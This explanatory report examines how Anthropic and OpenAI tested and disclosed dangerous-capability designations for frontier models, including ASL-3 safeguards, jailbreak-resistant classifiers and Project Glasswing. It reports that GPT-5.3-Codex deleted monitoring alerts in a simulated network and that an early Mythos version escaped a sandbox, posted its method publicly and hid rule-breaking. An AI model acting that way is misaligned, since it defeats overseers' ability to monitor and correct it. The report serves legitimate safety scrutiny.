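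Anthropic read this evidence fairly when it decided not to call Opus 4 either dangerous or safe. The first virology task and Deloitte's specialists gave some support for calling it dangerous, but the participants' errors, the weapons questions and the screening test gave some support for calling it safe.

Anthropic's judgment on Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's method calls for further evaluation. The uplift trial had used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3 because Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4 and specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. For both models, Anthropic considered the scores but did not base its decision on them alone.

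Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, which has a threshold of substantial help to a moderately resourced state program. An outside specialist assessed the model for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping experts develop new threats.

Outsiders could only partly check Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic gave the full assessment to the partners that had tested the model but withheld some thresholds and results from the public because they were sensitive. Its policy also committed it to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2. Readers of the system card could see that the results were mixed and redo the trial's arithmetic, but they could not see the plans or the grading.

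In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic later explained that a test of knowledge cannot show whether a model is useful in practice, and that the model should be compared with the internet, the most accessible alternative.

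### What ASL-3 added

ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft. The most important measure against misuse is Constitutional Classifiers, additional AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Although the CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, the classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

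Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions. It reasoned that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would be little use. Slower systems search past conversations for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Outside firms watch forums and black markets, and researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Vetted organizations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

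The evidence that the classifiers work is encouraging but indirect. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the deployed classifiers are smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, so they may be easier to beat. The policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In the report, Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible.

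The measures against theft protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run Claude without the classifiers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the files are very large, a thief would have to move them slowly or cause a spike in traffic that security staff could notice and block. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop a government determined to steal the model.

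### How long the company knew first

Anthropic published the announcement, the system card and the two safeguards reports at launch. This fulfilled the commitment in its policy to provide a summary of the capability findings "when we deploy a model". For a model it did not deploy publicly, it expected to share the details with the US government instead.

Outsiders can only estimate a range for how long Anthropic alone knew what the model could do. The company tested versions of the model throughout training, and the training data included public web pages as of March 2025, so the finished model was less than three months old at its release. The system card reports a survey of researchers on how well the model did their work, so staff had used it before release. The policy set a target of about a month for testing and reaching a decision once a model was notably more capable than the last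 one tested.

The best evidence of the timing is Perrigo's exclusive report for Time, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, had spoken to the magazine earlier in May, while the company was finalizing the safeguards. He stressed that Anthropic was trying to be prepared and did not want the measures to affect customers. A journalist therefore knew something of these preparations before the public did.

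Time published the article too early on launch day, took it down, and restored it at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, when the model became available. The restored page was timestamped 6:45 a.m., and the three-hour difference suggests that someone confused Eastern and Pacific time. For a few hours at most, readers could have learned from the article that an unannounced model had triggered ASL-3.

The article was also blunter than the company's own documents. Kaplan told Time that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. He added that the company was not claiming to know for sure that the model was risky. Both statements fit the evidence, but a reader who saw only the first would have gotten a much stronger impression of the risk than the system card supports.

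An attentive reader could have inferred a good deal before May 22. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, including the classifiers, the slower monitoring and the response to jailbreaks. The warning with Sonnet 3.7 followed in February. Before the launch, the company also ran a reward program in which researchers attacked the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. But nobody outside the company could have known that a particular model had produced results Anthropic could not explain away. Even a one-line statement of that fact when the company reached its decision would have given the public some notice.

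### Promises that changed before the launch

Anthropic had altered its policy twice in the two months before the launch, and critics objected to both changes.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before its models reached the one below, so it should have defined ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise included tests that would warn when models were nearing the next level. Anthropic dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups and that the promise added needless complexity. It said it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog records the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's website for that date leaves it out.

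On launch day, a journalist reported that Anthropic had released the model without meeting the original requirement. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

That reply is correct but incomplete. Anthropic had defined the weapons threshold above CBRN-3 and tested Opus 4 against it. But it had not specified the safeguards needed for a model past that threshold, and wrote only that it planned to add them. The detailed warning tests in the original promise were also missing.

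The other change, made on May 14, eight days before the launch, narrowed the security standard. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it aimed to stop. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

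Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that amateurs are more likely to get dangerous help through a widely shared jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk.

The day after the launch, an AI safety researcher disputed this, arguing that the definition might cover a large share of technical staff and that criminal groups usually get in by taking over an employee's account. People might also steal a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it. The researcher suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company had been violating its own policy until it changed the policy. The researcher acknowledged that temporary measures could have kept Anthropic in compliance and that outsiders had no way to find out.

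No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke its policy. The timing justifies the suspicion, however, because the company explained why it made the change but not why it made it that week. One reply to the researcher was that a company may reasonably lower a requirement when it understands the risk better, and that everyone should expect this with voluntary policies. But people outside a company can press it to keep a standard only if they have time to read the change and respond, and eight days gave them very little time.

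Anthropic responded that it cannot change the policy at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. These are real constraints, but they are all internal to the company. Time noted that breaking the policy carried no external penalty beyond possible damage to Anthropic's reputation.

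### What became of the levels

Anthropic had presented ASL-3 for Opus 4 as provisional, since it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. That testing did not produce a clear answer. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

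Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show other developers and governments evidence of danger and persuade them to act. It concluded that its own uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 left it with a weak case. A precautionary designation puts safeguards in place early, but it works poorly as a public warning because the developer does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its own models in July 2025.

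Anthropic counted ASL-3 as a success because it had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It was much less hopeful about the higher levels, which it acknowledged were still largely undefined. Some of the protections it had in mind, such as security against the most capable governments, might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic thought that defining ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy would defeat the purpose, and it restructured the policy before reaching that level.

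Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the name ASL-3 for a minimum set of protections. The company promises to maintain or improve those protections for models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new ones, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. Neither promise involves moving to a higher numbered level. Instead of the levels, the policy calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

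The levels therefore no longer determine when Anthropic makes an announcement. Anthropic is now due to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, how someone could misuse them and the protections in place. A careful reader should learn more from these reports than from the name of a level, but they lack the simple public signal of May 2025, when anyone could see that a model had moved from one category to another. That signal was always incomplete, because the 2025 policy had no threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which prompted Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

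## What did OpenAI's "High" capability designations reveal, and when?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, had a threshold for cyberattacks as well as one for biological and chemical weapons. In each area, OpenAI first published a forecast about its coming models, then released a model that it treated as "High". The gap was 29 days for biology, in the summer of 2025, and 57 days for cybersecurity, the following winter. OpenAI had not established in either case that the model had crossed the threshold.

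### What "High" means and who decides

In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. In cybersecurity, it reaches the threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks someone can carry out. OpenAI says a model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. The only higher level is "Critical".

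*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called the cybersecurity threshold vague. It also pointed out that models might make human hackers far more effective before the models automate anything. Such a model could stay below High if the threshold is read literally.

The Safety Advisory Group recommends a classification, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but those experts have no vote.

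By publishing the designations, OpenAI kept its promise to report results for major deployments. Its framework does not require it to publish forecasts, but does commit it to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Both forecasts came with a list of safeguards.

### Biology: from forecast to ChatGPT agent

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. Its current models, including o3, were still below it. OpenAI did not name the upcoming models or give any test scores, and it conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

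Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported that OpenAI gave no exact date, but that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the "High" level. He was more worried about amateurs copying threats that experts already understood than about entirely new threats.

OpenAI had already warned in February that its models were on the cusp of helping novices, but only in one sentence of a system card, a type of document few people outside the field read. The June statement was firmer and made the news.

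OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for its user, on July 17, 2025. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so. It called this a precaution and wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

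The test results were mixed:

- On 350 virology questions with images, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. It did better than any of them at correcting errors in laboratory protocols, but its score was still below the median expert's 42%.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found the agent roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.
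- Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10.

The seven experts thought the agent would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The threshold, however, is about novices. OpenAI's list of biology tests did not include a trial comparing people with and without the model. A trial of this kind was the most direct evidence Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4.

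During SecureBio's testing, the agent also stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and on some questions its scores fell below o3's.

OpenAI based its decision on the cumulative effect of recent improvements. Each looked minor, but the earlier models had been close to the threshold, so several small steps together might have crossed it. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous this model was.

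The designation also committed OpenAI to tighter security against theft. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published the week after the card, noted that OpenAI had not said whether the required controls were in place. It added that a claim to have them would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology too. By February 2026, this designation was routine for the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 48% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, well above the 36.4% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Astra scored below the provisional thresholds for Critical on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. The High label in biology was therefore news only the first time, and readers had to look at each later model's scores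 to learn whether anything had changed.

### Cybersecurity: from forecast to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made its second forecast on December 10, 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" in cybersecurity. This was more cautious than the June forecast because it described the company's preparations and did not quite predict that a model would reach that level.

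It did, however, include scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, scored 76% in November. OpenAI had already published a version of this warning in the November system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

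The December post described High differently from the framework. It applied the term to models that could develop working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), or that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first description is close to the framework's definition of Critical. The second requires only assistance, while the framework's definition of High requires automation. Whether the forecast proved correct could therefore depend on which definition is used.

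On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that the attackers had always needed three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

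On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not classified as High. On CVE-Bench, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI uses this benchmark, which tests attacks on real web applications, to measure consistency. It ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the gap is about one challenge.

The big improvement was on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53%), with at least one success in 16 attempts counting as a pass. In one scenario that required avoiding detection, the model found a key that the testers had mistakenly left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model could not complete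 the scenario.

The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI therefore considered success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and concluded only that it could not rule High out.

Irregular, an outside security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, reported less dramatic results. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, had succeeded in 100%. In finding and exploiting flaws, the new model scored 72%, slightly worse than both older ones, and in evading defenses all three were about equal. It solved none of the challenges in a separate set based on realistic multi-stage operations. Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, so the comparison is rough. Still,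 an outsider with only Irregular's figures would have had little reason to place this model in a higher capability category than the older ones.

Sam Altman's post on X was less careful than the system card. Fortune (2026) reported that he described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". He was right in one sense, because as chief executive he has the final say on the classification. But most readers would have thought he meant that tests had shown the ability, and OpenAI had written the same day that it lacked definitive evidence.

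### How a forecast differs from a finding

A finding is about a particular model and comes with test results, and other people can run their own tests once the model is on sale. Irregular's figures are useful because they give readers grounds to question how large the step in capability was. A forecast comes earlier, but it is about models that outsiders cannot examine and may not be able to identify.

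Such a forecast is also very hard to prove wrong. OpenAI set no deadline in June, so the forecast would not have failed if no model had reached High by the autumn. The December statement would have been true even if no model had ever reached High, as long as the company really was planning as it described. OpenAI also decides when its own forecast has come true. Because it designates models as High as a precaution, a forecast that a model "will reach" High can appear confirmed when the company merely can't rule out that the model has done so.

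The June forecast may have been based partly on tests of an existing model. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it runs safety tests during training to get regular snapshots of what a model can do. ChatGPT agent launched 29 days later, so the company had probably already tested some version of it. If so, it could have told the public that a model in testing was close to the threshold, which would have been more informative than a general expectation.

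On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

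The August statement contained no scores. OpenAI published them on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), along with a firm finding that the model met the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

| Level | First warning in a separate post | First model released at that level | Notice | OpenAI's conclusion at release |
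|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 18, 2025, no model named | ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 | 29 days | No definitive evidence, treated as High |
| High, cybersecurity | December 10, 2025, no model named | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5, 2026 | 57 days | Could not rule it out, treated as High |
| Critical, cybersecurity | August 7, 2026, Astra named | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | 27 days | Model meets the threshold |

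The notice for Astra was the shortest of the three but probably the most useful, because people knew which model was coming and which threshold it might have crossed. It is also the closest OpenAI has come to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. For the two High designations, the public learned about the specific model on the day it became available.

The cybersecurity forecast has held up well. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High, and less than nine months after the December post it had a model at the level above High. The biology forecast is harder to judge because OpenAI made the first designations while unsure whether the models had reached High.

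### What others did with the time

There is little evidence that governments or defenders used either period to prepare. The best-documented event is the biodefense summit that OpenAI announced in its June forecast and held in July 2025. Government researchers and nongovernmental organizations attended. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran writes that they explored how OpenAI's models could help with biodefense and, to some extent, how to reduce the risk of misuse. Teran is a consultant to the biosecurity program of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The summit is not known to have led to any new rule or public program.

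The official response to OpenAI's December forecast was an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classed the warning as an "AI hazard", the monitor's category for credible harm that has not yet happened. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, took the warning as a reason to concentrate on basic protections. This was already good advice before December. A company can hardly do anything more specific without knowing which model is coming or which kinds of flaw it will be good at finding.

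OpenAI did the most. In December it promised a program to give people who defend computer systems better access to its models' cybersecurity abilities, and it launched one with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It also offered Aardvark, a tool that searches software for flaws and proposes repairs, free to some open-source projects. Work on biodefense took longer. The company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026 and a program for developers of biodefense tools in May. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan that includes access for government scientists, followed in June, almost a year after the forecast.

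That timetable suggests that no one could have done much in 29 days. A government agency would struggle to hire a specialist in that time, let alone change how it screens orders for synthetic DNA. The forecasts were more useful as a reason to start long projects than as notice of when a release would come.

### Responsible notice or advertising?

Teran regards the ChatGPT agent designation as an example for the industry to follow, because OpenAI acted before it had definitive evidence and published a detailed system card. Teran leaves several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access.

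OpenAI's restrictions on its own models support this view, because a company interested only in publicity could have issued the warning without annoying its customers. OpenAI trained its models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, which makes them less useful to honest biologists. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it sent some risky requests to a weaker model and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. However, any logged-in user could still use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default, subject to monitoring.

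OpenAI's posts give some support to the view that its warnings are also advertising. The June forecast began with drug discovery and better vaccines. Near the end, it described safety and security as sectors that "will pencil out for investors" and promised that OpenAI would actively help speed up new biosecurity companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the models' growing power showed why the United States should lead the worldwide construction of AI infrastructure, a position that suits an American AI company. The December post promoted Aardvark and invited readers to apply to use it.

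When a company warns that its product may soon be dangerously capable, it also signals to customers and investors that the product will soon be very capable, and press coverage can amplify this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, reported that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", although OpenAI's Critical tier is higher than High. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) said the December warning should surprise "exactly no one".

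Both views are right about part of the record, and outsiders cannot separate OpenAI's motives. It is more practical to check whether an announcement includes facts that make the product look less impressive. The system cards include such facts, among them OpenAI's experts' doubts about ChatGPT agent and Irregular's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the realistic multistage challenges. The two forecasts contain much less of this, and the only test scores in either showed a rise from 27% to 76% in three months.

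## Why did Anthropic announce Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it?

OpenAI put its first two "High" models on sale the same day it announced their designations. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published test results and a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would stop customers from misusing this ability. It gave the model to selected companies and nonprofits so that they could repair their software first. By the time of the announcement, the public had known about the model for 12 days, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement where anyone could find it.

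### The leak of March 26

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving a model to most of its staff, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and employees got an early version on February 24.

Fortune broke the news a month later. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft blog post that two security researchers had found among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The software behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Anthropic blamed human error and closed off the files after Fortune contacted it.

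The draft had headings and a publication date, which suggested a planned launch, though Anthropic called the files early drafts. Anthropic described the model in it as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to start with organizations that would use the model for defense, "giving them a head start". The plan to restrict access to defenders therefore predates the leak. Anthropic also wrote that it was going slowly because the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

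Anthropic's reply to Fortune was milder than its draft. A spokesperson confirmed a "step change" in ability, listed cybersecurity among the model's strengths, and described testing with early customers as standard practice. The statement Fortune printed did not repeat the draft's warning. Until April 7, the public knew of that warning only from the draft, which Anthropic had not meant to publish yet.

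It is unclear whether the leak brought the announcement forward. Some defenders already knew more about the model than Fortune's readers did. Many partners had been using it for several weeks by April 7, and the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had published a fix for a bug it found on March 25, the day before the leak. Willison (2026) traced the date of the fix through OpenBSD's public records in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

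### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), is named after the program that gave partners access to the model. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

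The best-known comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's leading model. Anthropic asked each model to build working attacks from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The system card describes 250 attempts, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 72%.

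The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Mozilla had already repaired the flaws in a newer version of Firefox, and Anthropic had removed several of the browser's other defenses. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, mistakenly described the result as 181 usable attacks built from flaws that Mythos Preview had found itself, which makes the result sound much broader than it was. When Anthropic took the two flaws out, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

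Anthropic was more open about costs than OpenAI had been with o3. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Anthropic was more worried about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks than about its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, names the ability to build attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning.

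Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April, but until then outsiders can't use the hash to check what the report says.

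The system card also included facts that reflected badly on the company. In one test, Anthropic asked an early version to escape from a closed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff, so the 24-hour review had not been enough. It reported no incidents this severe with the final version.

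Anthropic chose to withhold the model from the public. It said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The policy did call for an updated risk discussion if Anthropic released a much more capable model, and SB 53 may have required Anthropic to publish some of the information it did, depending on whether giving partners access counts as deployment. Anthropic continued to use the model heavily for its own programming and for producing data.

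### What independent tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

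The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended company. The model got stuck in a second simulation, of an industrial system.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one scale that mostly measures the ability to build attacks. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

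Some people had judged Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly equal. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was stronger and completed AISI's industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore referred to two versions with quite different results, much as "o3" had.

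### Who got access

Anthropic named 11 outside partners in April, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received the model. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block requests, because defenders often need to do things that look like attacks.

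Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It was also discussing the model's capabilities with US officials.

Anthropic published the first results after 45 days, in a May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). According to the update, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

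On June 2, 2026, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also gained access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

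In the June 2 post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities generally. A week later it released the successor model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic still had no solution for telling defenders from attackers, so it blocked much of the cybersecurity work in Fable 5 and kept the unblocked version, Mythos 5, for trusted partners. The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the April announcement, but without access to the abilities that had caused the delay.

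Anthropic then looked for ways to share the results of those abilities without handing over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on August 21, described a separate product that let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested repairs but could not ask the model to write an attack.

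On October 6, Anthropic widened direct access by adding Mythos 5.1 to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which had offered security professionals a single level of access to weaker models. The program now had three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing moved into the one called Specialized Access.

### Did defenders benefit?

Large organizations with their own security staff clearly found more security flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Epoch AI found that public records of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

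Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, is a harder case. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compiled Anthropic's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published newer ones. The November count covers discoveries by all Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
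| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to expect more patches, since the software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That no longer explains the oldest unpatched reports. Even if every patch counted in November was for a flaw reported by May 22, at least 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

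Not all of these are dangerous flaws. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without having them checked externally, partly because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, and some of these reports may have been wrong. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and may decide that others are not worth fixing. But several told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic acknowledges that checking and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck.

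Businesses have patched their own code faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that having people ready to make repairs mattered at least as much as having the most capable model.

The head start may also have been short. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, and less than five months after the April announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged to be at its Critical level for cybersecurity. CyberScoop reported that three security organizations expected defenders "to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers used AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

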